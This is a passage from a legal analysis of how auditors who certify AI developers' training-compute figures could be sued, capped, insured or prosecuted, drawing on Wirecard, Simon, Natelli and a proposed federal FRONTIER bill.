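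Verbruggen concedes that such lawsuits are too rare to change auditors' behaviour much, though even unsuccessful ones can draw attention to bad practice. Fear of being sued might also lead auditors to avoid dangerous work, but Verbruggen finds little conclusive evidence either way and notes that auditors can buy insurance or make the client promise to cover any damages they owe. That promise is worth little if the client is insolvent. PIP's insolvency is largely why its victims pursued TÜV.

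### When the developer sues its own auditor

A developer that loses money when the truth emerges may blame the auditor for missing the error. The claim is plausible if the developer's staff made an honest mistake, such as reusing an old template, though a court could reduce the damages for the developer's own carelessness. If the developer lied, the auditor can argue that a wrongdoer may not profit from its own wrong.

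New York applies this defence strictly. Managers at Refco, a commodities broker, had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars of bad debts, and after it collapsed a trustee sued its auditors and other advisers on behalf of its creditors. In *Kirschner v KPMG* (2010), the state's highest court held by four to three that the managers' fraud counted as the company's own unless they had totally abandoned its interests. A manager who leaves out 75 days of training to keep the developer below a threshold is acting for the developer's benefit, even if the board doesn't know. A claim by the developer, or by its trustee after a bankruptcy, would therefore probably fail in New York. New Jersey and Pennsylvania protect auditors less.

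English law has moved away from a similar position. In *Stone & Rolls v Moore Stephens* (2009), one man had used a company he controlled to defraud banks, and its liquidators sued the auditors for not noticing. The Lords rejected the claim by three to two. The UK Supreme Court has since confined that decision largely to its own facts, and in 2019 Lady Hale said that it could "finally be laid to rest". An English court might now let the developer sue the auditor if it had honest directors who knew nothing of the fraud. The developer might still have to bear any fine itself. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal did not let a supermarket recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed.

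### Harm that leaves no plaintiff

Some harm would leave nobody able to sue. If an unreviewed model exposes millions of people to a slightly higher risk, most of them will never suffer an injury that a court can compensate. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked people's files as possible matches for terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that 6,332 of these people could not claim damages in federal court because the agency had not sent their files to anyone. The French courts did compensate women for anxiety, but those women could show that they had a suspect implant. People exposed to the risk from an unreviewed model could not show anything so specific.

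Even actual losses may be too small or too scattered for victims to recover. If criminals used the model to steal $300 each from 10,000 people, the victims would lose $3 million in total, more than the auditor's fee. But none of them would pay lawyers and computer experts to prove that the false certificate led to a $300 loss, and a joint lawsuit would be difficult because each victim would have to show that the thief had used this model. The state may then be the only party that can practically act, by seeking a penalty instead of damages.

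## Limits on what an auditor can be made to pay

A claimant who proves duty, fault and loss may still recover only part of the loss, because many countries limit what an auditor has to pay. In the running example, the auditor charged $2 million. Suppose a court finds that the auditor's false certificate caused a loss of $200 million. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, the claimant could collect the whole sum from the auditor, even if the developer was mostly to blame. If the developer was insolvent, the auditor could not recover the developer's share.

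Limits on this liability come in several forms:

- A fixed cap is a maximum sum for each audit, whatever the loss.
- A fee multiple is a cap that rises with the fee, for instance to ten times what the client paid.
- Proportionate liability means that each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the loss, even if the others cannot pay theirs.
- A contractual limit is a maximum that the auditor and its client agree between themselves. It normally does not bind outsiders.
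- Immunity bars the claim altogether.

In June 2008 the European Commission recommended that EU countries limit the liability of auditors of listed companies. Each country could choose a cap, proportionate liability or a limit agreed between the auditor and the client. The limit would apply to claims by outsiders as well as by the client, but would not protect an auditor who intentionally broke its duties. The Commission feared that one huge claim could destroy one of the few firms able to audit the largest companies, and that insurers were selling too little cover. The recommendation was not binding, and national rules still differ widely.

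### Caps in Germany and Australia

Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code caps an auditor's liability at fixed amounts. Since a 2021 reform, the cap for each audit has depended on the client and on how careless the auditor was.

| Audited company | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Company with securities on a regulated market | €16 million | No cap |
| Other bank or insurer | €4 million | €32 million |
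| Any other company | €1.5 million | €12 million |

The liability caps do not apply to an auditor who acted intentionally, and the parties cannot agree to lower them. They cover only legally required audits of accounts. For other work, which would include a compute certificate, German auditors' standard terms commonly limit liability for ordinary negligence to €4 million.

Suppose Germany extended its statutory caps to compute certificates, and a euro is worth $1.15. Many AI developers have no listed shares, so the lowest cap would apply to their auditors. An auditor who carelessly tested only the first 100 days of logs would pay about $1.7 million of the $200 million loss, which is less than its fee. If the developer was listed, the auditor would pay $18.4 million. But a listed developer's auditor who looked at no logs might be grossly negligent, and would then owe the full $200 million.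 The parties could spend years arguing over whether the auditor was careless or grossly negligent, since more than $180 million would depend on it.

Australia lets professional bodies apply for caps on their members' liability. A state council approves each scheme for up to five years, and members must carry insurance or hold assets to match the cap. The cap may be a fixed sum, a multiple of the fee or a combination of the two. For audit work, the accountants' body Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand has long set caps by fee band, from A$2 million for fees below A$100,000 to A$75 million for fees of A$2.5 million or more. The US$2 million fee in the example is about A$3 million, so the top band would apply and the auditor would pay at most about US$50 million.

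The Australian caps do not apply to fraud, or to claims for death or personal injury. They also would not protect a specialist AI auditor that did not belong to an approved professional body. Australia also has proportionate liability for most claims for financial loss. If a judge found the auditor 20% responsible for a $200 million loss, the auditor would owe $40 million, and the cap would make no difference.

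### Agreements with the client

British company law generally forbids a company to excuse its auditor in advance for negligence in auditing its accounts. Since 2008 it has made an exception for a liability limitation agreement. The agreement can cover only one financial year, the shareholders must approve it, and the company must disclose it. It can set the limit as a sum of money, by a formula or as the auditor's fair share of the blame. If the limit is lower than is fair and reasonable, the court raises it to a fair and reasonable amount. In deciding that amount, the court must ignore whether the company could recover the rest from someone else.

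An agreement limiting the auditor's liability to its share would reduce the $200 million to $40 million if that share was 20%. A judge might well refuse to apply an agreement that limited the auditor's liability to its $2 million fee. The special rules do not apply to a compute certificate, so a British auditor could limit its liability in its engagement letter without asking the shareholders. The Unfair Contract Terms Act would usually still require that limit to be reasonable.

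Large listed companies have rarely adopted these agreements. Those that also sell shares in the United States have a particular reason not to, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission has held for decades that an accountant is not independent if its client has agreed to pay for the consequences of the accountant's own negligence (to "indemnify" it). The Commission reasons that the risk of having to pay is one of the main things that keep an auditor objective.

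That rule applies to accountants who audit financial statements filed with the Commission, so a specialist compute auditor could accept an indemnity without breaking it. But Illinois's AI Act and the federal FRONTIER bill both forbid an auditor to have a financial interest in the developer. An indemnity has value only while the developer is solvent, so an auditor that relied on one would have a reason not to report a figure that might bankrupt the developer. A regulator could plausibly treat the indemnity as a financial interest.

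### Proportionate liability in American securities cases

Accounting firms lobbied for the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In suits under the Securities Exchange Act, including Rule 10b-5 claims, the 1995 act makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if it knowingly broke the law. A defendant that was merely reckless pays its own share, which the jury sets as a percentage.

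The Act makes two exceptions for cases in which another defendant cannot pay. A person with a net worth under $200,000 who lost more than a tenth of it can still collect the full loss from any defendant. Other claimants can collect more from each solvent defendant, up to an extra half of that defendant's own share.

Suppose a jury finds the developer 80% responsible for the $200 million loss and the auditor, who ignored the engineer's remark about reinforcement learning, 20% responsible. The auditor owes $40 million. If the developer is insolvent and the claimants are large funds, the auditor owes another $20 million and the funds bear the remaining $140 million. If the auditor knew the compute figure was false, it owes the full $200 million.

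This protection does not cover an auditor sued under section 11 over a registration statement. That auditor can be jointly and severally liable for carelessness alone.

The next table assumes that a legislature has applied each rule to compute certificates. It also assumes that the loss is $200 million, the fee is $2 million, the auditor bears 20% of the blame and the developer is insolvent.

| Rule | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence | Knowing falsehood |
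|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| German cap, listed developer | $18.4 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| German cap, other developer | $1.7 million | $13.8 million | $200 million |
| Ten times the fee, except for fraud | $20 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Australian top band, without proportionate liability | About $50 million | About $50 million | $200 million |
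| British agreement based on the auditor's share | $40 million | $40 million, if still fair | $200 million |
| US 1995 Act, large funds suing | No claim | $60 million, if also reckless | $200 million |
| Contractual limit equal to the fee, developer suing | $2 million | Often $200 million | $200 million |
| Complete immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Only immunity would protect an auditor who lied. The other rules would protect a careless auditor, but how much depends heavily on their details. Under the lowest cap, the auditor would pay less than a hundredth of the loss.

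### Wirecard and EY

The largest test of Germany's limits involves Wirecard, a payments company that went bankrupt in 2020 after announcing that €1.9 billion in cash was missing. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for 2014 to 2018. According to Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026), EY first refused approval in the summer of 2020, for the 2019 accounts.

*BGH* (Fiedler, 2025) reports that some 50,000 shareholders registered claims of about €8.5 billion in Wirecard's insolvency, where only €650 million was available. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that these were not ordinary insolvency claims. The shareholders will almost certainly get nothing from the estate, according to the law firm FGS's *Wirecard Ruling* (2025), so EY is the remaining defendant with money.

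Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has sued EY in Stuttgart for €1.5 billion. Reuters' *Wirecard lawsuit against EY claims 1.5 billion euros in damages* (2023) also mentions an investor suit for more than €700 million, filed a week earlier.

The administrator is claiming on behalf of the audited company, so section 323 applies directly. But the 2021 figures do not apply, because the disputed audits were earlier. Under the old rule, an auditor of a listed company was liable for at most €4 million per audit, even for gross negligence, unless it had acted intentionally. Five capped audits would come to €20 million, little more than 1% of what the administrator wants, so he has to prove intent to get substantially more.

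The evidence of what EY's staff knew is likely to be in EY's own files. EY resisted handing them over, but heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports that the Federal Court of Justice largely sided with the administrator and ordered the firm to provide information and access. An auditor appointed to investigate could not understand how EY had approved the 2016 accounts without reservation and spoke of "serious failings", according to a court text in the magazine of Germany's chamber of auditors, WPK (2026). Even with serious failings, the old rule would cap what the administrator could recover for that year at €4 million, while under the 2021 rule such failings might remove the cap.

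Under the reasoning of a judgment reproduced in the legal database Omnilex (2018), Section 323 gives a claim only to the audited company, not to its shareholders or creditors. EY has used the same argument. In City A.M.'s *German law firm launches class action lawsuit against EY over Wirecard scandal*, an EY spokesperson said that an auditor is liable to investors only if it acted with intent, and that EY's teams had worked to the best of their knowledge.

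Investors can still sue in tort. In *Urteil vom 17. Januar 2019*, the regional appeal court OLG Dresden (2019) held that an auditor may owe an investor damages if it breached section 332 of the Commercial Code, which makes a false audit report a crime. Under another provision, anyone who intentionally harms others in a way that offends good morals is liable. German courts can infer the necessary intent if an auditor certified something without any real basis. The size of the cap therefore hardly matters to most German investors, because it does not apply to either claim and investors who can prove only carelessness usually have no claim.

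Thousands of shareholders tried to establish EY's liability through a model case, in which one court decides common questions for everyone. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest civil court (BayObLG) ruled in its *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025) that claims over breaches of audit duties did not belong in the model case. The law on model cases at the time covered false information given to the capital market, and according to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025), the court reasoned that the company, not the auditor, publishes the audit opinion. Parliament has since extended the law to audit opinions, but the change came too late for this case.

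The model claimant and 1,076 others appealed. In a decision reported in October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice rejected all the appeals, according to Knauth. Investors may still sue EY individually for breach of its audit duties. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because courts can now resume the suits they had suspended while the model case was pending.

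Two lower courts had put a suit against EY by a bank that lent money to Wirecard on hold until the model case was decided. In February 2026 the Federal Court of Justice held that the model case was only for people suing as investors, so a lender could proceed separately, as the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026) explains. Suing in the United States is not an easy way to avoid these problems. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed EY's German firm from a securities suit in December 2023 because the court had no jurisdiction over it, according to King & Spalding's *Court Grants EY Germany's Motion to Dismiss in Wirecard AG Litigation* (2023).

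None of these rulings decides whether EY was at fault. More than six years after the collapse, the main disputes have been about which court should hear the claims, who may bring them and who may see the files, and these procedural disputes have so far protected EY at least as well as the cap has.

### Immunity in the FRONTIER bill

Section 5(q) of the federal FRONTIER bill would go further than any of the caps. Under the July 2026 US House text, a licensed IVO would be immune from all claims, under federal and state law, for loss "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk that materialises. The immunity would apply only if the risk came from a frontier model that the IVO had assessed and the IVO held its licence at the time.

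The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A claimant must show that the defendant:

- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knew that it had no legal or factual justification; and
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

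The PREP Act also makes this standard harder to prove than recklessness. The auditor who ignored the engineer's remark and the one who copied the developer's spreadsheet would therefore not be liable. Even the auditor who certified a figure it knew to be false could try to avoid liability by arguing that its purpose was to keep a client.

The claimant would have to prove both the misconduct and its causal link to the injury by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one but lower than the criminal one. Only federal courts could hear the case. The claimant could not demand the IVO's documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed the Act and all the official rules and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

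#### A false compute figure

The immunity depends on the disaster, not on the kind of error in the report. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Section 5(q) would not apply if a false compute figure led only to an official investigation.

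The results could be odd in a case like that of the hospital patient in the previous section. If one patient died in an attack that caused little other damage, the family could sue the IVO for ordinary negligence, though causation would be difficult to prove. If the same attack killed 60 patients, their families could sue only by proving wilful misconduct.

The same happens with property damage. If the $200 million were all the damage and nobody was hurt, the incident would be too small to count as a catastrophe, and the IVO could owe the full sum. But if it were one company's share of a $1.5 billion disaster, the IVO would owe that company nothing, even if the IVO had lied.

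A claimant's best reply would be that the IVO never assessed the model. An assessment under the bill covers the developer's safety framework and handling of risk, not the counting of operations. If a false figure had kept the model off the developer's list of frontier models, the IVO might never have looked at it except to certify its compute. But if the IVO had also assessed the model, the bill could protect the IVO even against a claim over a separate compute certificate. The bill requires a link between the loss and the disaster, and between the IVO and the model, but it does not require the claim to be about the assessment.

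#### An investor's loss

An investor who lost money because the true compute figure came out could still sue the IVO, since no catastrophe would have happened. If the shares fell because the model had caused a catastrophe, the immunity would probably block the claim. It covers "all claims for loss" relating to a catastrophe, which includes a fall in the share price after one. The investor might argue that the loss came from the false certificate, but "relating to" is a broad phrase. The exception would not help, because it covers only death and serious injury.

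The bill excludes lost share value from its definition of property, which affects whether an event is large enough to be a catastrophe. Once a catastrophe has occurred, the immunity still covers investors' claims.

#### The yearly compliance auditor

The auditor who does the yearly compliance check under section 4(c) of the bill does not need a licence, and section 5(q) protects only licensed IVOs. That auditor would remain exposed to ordinary negligence claims, while an IVO examining the same developer would be protected from most of them.

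A licensed firm that did both jobs might be protected in both, for the same reason that applies to compute certificates. It is uncertain whether an IVO's subcontractors would share its immunity. The bill would have them "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations, but does not expressly give them the immunity.

### The arguments over immunity

Supporters of immunity can argue that no fee or insurance policy could cover the losses from a disaster that kills thousands of people, and that an IVO does not build or release the model. Lord Steyn made much the same argument for the ship surveyors in *Marc Rich*, partly because he feared they would otherwise refuse the riskiest work. Congress acted on a similar fear when it protected vaccine makers in the PREP Act. Supporters can add that victims could still sue the developer, because section 5(q) gives developers no immunity, and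 that an IVO that broke the rules could lose its licence.

Opponents can reply that a developer may be insolvent after a catastrophe, as PIP was, which would leave victims with nobody to sue. The PREP Act set up a federal fund to compensate people seriously injured by a protected product, but the FRONTIER bill has no such fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission's objection to indemnities is also stronger against immunity, because immunity removes the auditor's risk of paying without relying on the client's money.

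The argument from scale supports a cap better than it supports immunity. A cap of $20 million would protect an IVO from ruin, just as it would protect a financial auditor, while leaving it liable for up to that amount. Scale also does not explain why an IVO that lies should be immune when the disaster destroys property without injuring anyone. Every other limit in this section makes an exception for deliberate falsehood, and Congress could add one here without exposing IVOs to claims for honest mistakes.

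### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can pay victims without bankrupting the auditor. German public accountants must already carry professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims over careless work. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before sale, to take out appropriate liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. The Act does not extend this rule to people who certify the compute of general-purpose models. The FRONTIER bill does not require IVOs to carry insurance.

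The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that AI developers should have to carry insurance against the harm they could cause, so that a company too small to pay for a disaster would have to pay a premium in advance. The same reasoning applies to an audit firm too small to pay the damages it might owe. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed a larger change after the Enron scandal. A company would buy insurance against errors in its accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. Under a similar scheme for compute reports, the auditor would work for the insurer, which loses money if a reported figure is false, instead of the company, which gains.

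Congress has also combined required insurance with a cap on liability. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company that sells approved anti-terrorism technology must carry the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security sets, and its liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount. If a similar law required an IVO to carry $50 million, victims with losses of $200 million would share the $50 million, whereas under section 5(q) they would usually get nothing from the IVO.

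It is doubtful that insurers would sell enough cover. An AI auditor can apply for ordinary professional indemnity insurance, but no insurer appears to offer a standard policy written for AI auditors. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insure businesses that build or use AI systems. Some general insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional liability policies that removes cover for claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI. An insurer could cite such a clause to refuse a claim from an auditor who had only counted a model's training operations.

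Victims can also receive less than a policy's stated limit. In a Wirecard case about insurance for company directors, the Federal Court of Justice let insurers deduct defence costs from the sum insured where the contract allows it, according to *D&O* (2026). Auditors' policies can contain a similar clause. If a compute auditor had $20 million of cover and spent $6 million on lawyers and computer experts, $14 million would remain for a $200 million loss.

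Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing as well. A compulsory policy would therefore cover an auditor who forgot to ask about the last 75 days, but might not cover one who read the logs and lied. To solve this problem in motor insurance, many countries make the insurer pay the victim, then let it recover the money from the driver. A law on compute certificates could do the same for auditors.

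## Penalties and prosecutions for a false certificate

A government can withdraw an auditor's licence, seek a civil penalty or prosecute, even if nobody has lost money. But most penalties in AI law apply to developers, so a case against an auditor would usually depend on older laws about fraud and false statements.

### Licences and fines

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, as Latham & Watkins point out. Large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer in the example could have to pay if it skipped the yearly audit because its false figure was below the threshold. The auditor who certified the figure would owe nothing under the Act and would have no AI auditing licence to lose, although an auditor who is an accountant could lose their accountancy licence.

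The Act leaves other law in force, so the attorney general could try the state's consumer fraud statute, which allows penalties of up to $50,000 for deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission has used a similar federal law against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked each site every year. In 2014 the Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and the company settled for $200,000. A compute auditor that advertised checks it never made would risk a similar case.

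The New York State Assembly bill on third-party verifiers would also fine only developers, though from 2029 the state could revoke a verifier's accreditation. The fines in the IVO section of the federal FRONTIER bill, up to $1 million a day, are also for developers. The US House text requires the Commerce Department to revoke the licence of any IVO that fails to meet its obligations, so an IVO that knowingly made a material misrepresentation would lose its licence.

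An IVO could also lose its licence without lying. The department would have to revoke it if the IVO departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously weakened its work. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The firm that does the yearly compliance audit needs no licence, so the department could not punish it this way.

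The rest of the bill contains one harsher penalty that might apply to an auditor. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully violated the order, or induced someone else to, could face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the Secretary suspended training of the model in the example, and the auditor certified that the chips were idle while knowing that training continued, prosecutors could argue that the auditor had helped the developer break the order. The immunity in section 5(q) would probably not protect the auditor, because it covers "claims for loss", not prosecutions.

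Regulators of financial auditors have wider powers. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients. The ban probably cost EY more than the fine. A similar ban could close a firm that only certifies AI compute reports.

### Claims on public money

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes recklessness and deliberate ignorance. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

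The government can pursue an auditor that never asked it for anything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deloitte & Touche Agrees to Pay $149.5 Million to Settle Claims* describes the case of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a mortgage lender that had to send the housing department annual audit reports in order to issue federally insured loans. Deloitte supplied the reports for 2002 to 2008, while the lender was allegedly selling loans that did not exist and pledging others twice. When borrowers defaulted, the loans' holders could claim on the insurance. The government alleged that Deloitte had knowingly departed from auditing standards, and that its reports had let the lender keep issuing insured loans until it collapsed in 2009.

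Deloitte settled for $149.5 million in February 2018, so no court ruled on the government's theory. HUD OIG's *Final Civil Action* (2018) reports that $115 million of this was restitution to the housing department. Deloitte therefore paid about 1.3 times the restitution, far less than the triple damages it risked at trial. Deloitte said it settled to avoid the risk and uncertainty of litigation, according to Zawya's *Deloitte to pay $149.5mln to US over failed mortgage lender*.

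A compute certificate normally determines whether a safety law applies and doesn't affect government payments. The False Claims Act could matter if a federal agency bought access to the model under a contract that required a certified compute figure, or if a developer needed the certificate to get a grant. In either case, the auditor's position would be much like Deloitte's.

The law also covers people who use false records to avoid paying money they owe the government. Illinois has its own version, and the Illinois General Assembly text makes large frontier developers share the cost of running the AI Act. If the developer in the example should have paid $1 million and used the false certificate to avoid paying, the state could seek $3 million plus penalties from an auditor who knew the certificate was false or was reckless about whether it was. The auditor might answer that the state lost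 nothing because the other developers covered the full cost. The state would find it harder to claim fines the developer escaped. In *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company does not owe a fine before it is imposed.

### Four offences

Three American crimes and one British one fit a false certificate most closely.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum penalty |
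|---|---|---|
| False statement, 18 USC 1001 | The defendant knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement, or used a document containing one, in a matter within federal jurisdiction | 5 years in prison |
| Wire fraud, 18 USC 1343 | The defendant joined a scheme to get money or property through material falsehoods, intended to defraud, and used interstate or international electronic communications | Usually 20 years |
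| Falsifying records, 18 USC 1519 | The defendant knowingly falsified a record, intending to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the handling of a federal matter | 20 years |
| Misleading audit report, Companies Act 2006, s 507 | An accountant knowingly or recklessly caused an audit report on a company's annual accounts to include something materially misleading, false or deceptive | A fine |

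The false-statement offence in section 1001 does not require an oath, and the agency need not have believed the statement. The statement need only have been capable of influencing a decision, as a figure on the wrong side of a threshold plainly would be. But the offence covers only federal matters, and no federal law now depends on the 10^26 threshold. An auditor who lied only to an Illinois agency would therefore normally be outside section 1001, and state prosecutors would have to use their own laws on fraud and false documents.

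Wire fraud has a different limit, because the scheme must aim to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an unissued state gambling licence is not property. A developer that lies only to escape safety rules may therefore not be committing wire fraud, but one that uses the false certificate to raise $500 million from investors is. The auditor could not defend itself by arguing that the investors got a better model than they expected. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court upheld the conviction of a contractor that had won public painting jobs by lying about its suppliers, even though the painting was satisfactory.

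The records offence covers the auditor's own files as well as its certificate. An auditor would commit it if it wrote in its files that it had tested logs for all 175 days, when it had tested only 100, to mislead a federal agency that might ask. The agency need not have opened an investigation.

Section 507 is the only one of the four that expressly punishes recklessness. Under English criminal law, an auditor who never thought about the risk is not reckless, however careless. The section applies only to reports on annual accounts, so it does not cover compute certificates. A British prosecutor could instead use the Fraud Act 2006, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Act applies to someone who dishonestly makes a statement, knowing that it is or might be untrue, and intends somebody to gain or lose money by it.

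### Convicted despite the profession's standards

Only about five federal prosecutions of auditors were known when three accountants at Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery appealed their convictions. In *United States v. Simon*, Friendly (1969) explained why the appeal court upheld the convictions.

The accountants had certified the 1962 accounts of Continental Vending. Its president, Harold Roth, had been financing his stock market dealings with the company's money. Continental lent it to Valley, a company Roth ran, and Valley lent it to him. By the time the accountants signed, Valley owed Continental $3.9 million and could not repay it because Roth could not repay Valley.

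Roth offered securities as collateral. A footnote in the accounts described them only as "certain marketable securities" and stated that they were worth more than the net amount Valley owed. The accountants had calculated that net amount by subtracting about $1 million that Continental owed Valley, although they could not properly offset the two debts. The footnote did not mention Roth's borrowing, or that about 80% of the collateral consisted of Continental's own shares and debentures, which would lose their value if Continental failed. Continental mailed the accounts on 20 February 1963. Five days later the collateral, which the accountants had valued at $2.98 million, was worth $395,000.

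At the trial, eight leading accountants testified that, apart from the subtraction, the footnote complied with professional standards. The defence wanted the judge to tell jurors that they could convict only if the defendants had wilfully disregarded those standards. The judge instead told them that compliance was "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive" evidence of good faith. Friendly agreed. He reasoned that the standards cover the usual case, in which an accountant has no reason to doubt that managers are honest, but that an accountant who knows the president is looting the company has to disclose it.

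The accountants plainly did not expect to profit, and the prosecution did not have to show that they did. Four days before the accounts went out, Carl Simon, the senior partner, asked Continental for about $13,000 still owed for the previous year's audit. An employee gave him a cheque and said, "This is going to bounce." The government argued that the three men wanted to hide their own failures in earlier years, but Judge Friendly held that it only had to prove that they had certified a statement they knew was false. The trial judge fined Simon $7,000 and the other two $5,000 each, and sent nobody to prison.

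Compute auditors have fewer standards to rely on than accountants. Suppose a developer calls its 75 days of reinforcement learning "safety training", and an industry guideline lets it leave such work out of its compute report. If the auditor knows that the label is false, complying with the guideline will not protect the auditor from liability. But Friendly noted that the accountants' experts had relied on general judgement and could not point to a specific rule, so an auditor would have a much better defence if the applicable rule clearly excluded those 75 days and the certificate named the rule.

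### Convicted over a client's figures

Anthony Natelli ran the Washington office of the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. In 1968 managers at his client, National Student Marketing, told him about sales that customers had agreed to only orally. Natelli let the company add $1.7 million of these sales to its accounts after the financial year had ended, which turned a loss into a profit of $388,031. By May 1969 the company had written off more than $1 million of them.

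National Student Marketing later needed to send shareholders a statement before they voted on several mergers (Gurfein, 1975, *United States v. Natelli*). Natelli and Joseph Scansaroli, who supervised the audit, deducted written-off sales from the figures of companies that the company had since bought. A footnote could have explained this, but Natelli struck out the explanation, and the jury could infer that he was hiding his earlier mistake. Gurfein held that an accountant who learns that certified accounts are substantially false, and has a chance to correct them, must do so.

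Under this rule, a compute auditor committed no crime if it certified last year's figure without knowing that the figure left out reinforcement learning, but it may commit one if it discovers the omission this year and helps the developer word a new report so that nobody notices.

The second charge concerned profits that Natelli had not audited. At about 3 a.m. on the day the statement was due to be printed, he refused to count a sale of more than $1 million to Pontiac. Within hours, a salesman produced a letter from Eastern Airlines confirming an $820,000 deal. Natelli called the substitution "weird" but never checked with Eastern. He argued that he had no duty to verify unaudited figures. Gurfein accepted this for ordinary cases, but not for an accountant who already knew how the client's earlier sales had turned out. The same reasoning would apply to a compute auditor hired only for limited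 assurance.

Natelli received a one-year sentence, of which he had to serve 60 days, and a $10,000 fine. The court thought there was enough evidence that Scansaroli had knowingly helped to conceal the write-offs, but he had no authority to reject the Eastern deal and had only adjusted the figures on Natelli's orders. Since the jury might have convicted him over Eastern alone, the court ordered a retrial. It later reinstated his conviction, then ordered a retrial again (*United States v. Natelli*, 2d Cir. 1977). A junior compute auditor who enters a figure on a partner's orders would have a similar defence, unless the junior knew that the 75 days were missing and helped to hide them.

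### Wilful blindness

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can later deny knowing it. American courts treat this wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case that criminal courts also follow, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

The judge in Natelli's trial gave a looser instruction, which let the jury find knowledge if Natelli acted in "reckless disregard" of the truth or deliberately closed his eyes to it. Gurfein approved the instruction because Natelli had a duty to find out the facts and had seen that they were suspicious. *Global-Tech* says expressly that recklessness is not enough, so a defendant today would have a good argument for a stricter instruction.

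The difference matters for the lead auditor, who heard the engineer's remark about reinforcement learning. The auditor realised only that the total might be far too low, not that it probably was, and failing to ask a question is not clearly a deliberate step. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the auditor had told a colleague to stop downloading the later job logs, or had asked the developer to keep that engineer out of future meetings.

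### When the firm is guilty too

In the United States, a firm is generally guilty of a crime if an employee or partner commits it while doing the firm's work and at least partly to benefit the firm, even if the other partners don't know. Federal courts have convicted companies even when the employee disobeyed instructions, and the rule also covers partnerships. If one partner certified the false figure to keep a $2 million client, the firm could be guilty as well. Prosecutors can choose to charge only the individual accountants, as they did in *Simon* and *Natelli*.

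English law long made it much harder to convict a large firm than a small one, because prosecutors usually had to prove the guilt of someone at the very top. Since December 2023, a firm has also been guilty of fraud and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. Since September 2025, a large organisation has also been guilty of an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The big accounting firms qualify, but a specialist compute auditor with 30 staff would not.

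### Which auditors in the example are criminals

The next table uses the same five grades of fault. It assumes that the developer sends the certificate to a federal regulator and uses it to raise $500 million, and that Parliament has extended section 507 to compute certificates.

| What the auditor did | American false statement or wire fraud | British section 507 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all the logs, which the developer had disguised | No | No |
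| Tested only the logs for the declared 100 days | No | No |
| Copied the spreadsheet and looked at no logs | Only if it lied about its work | Only if it knowingly or recklessly misdescribed its work |
| Ignored the engineer's remark | Only if the jury finds wilful blindness | Yes |
| Calculated the true total and certified the lower one | Yes | Yes |

The auditor who copied the spreadsheet may have believed the figure, and carelessness is not a crime under any of these laws. But if the certificate stated that the auditor had examined the job logs, the auditor knew that statement was false. Gurfein quotes an earlier decision that accountants cannot escape conviction if they "have represented a knowledge they knew they did not possess". The same reasoning would apply to the auditor who tested only 100 days of logs if it claimed to have tested them all.

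Even an auditor who lied might escape prosecution if the developer only posted the certificate on a website and did not use it to raise money or send it to a federal agency. In that case, none of the three American offences would clearly apply. A legislature could close this gap by making it a crime to certify a compute figure knowing that it is false, whoever receives the certificate.

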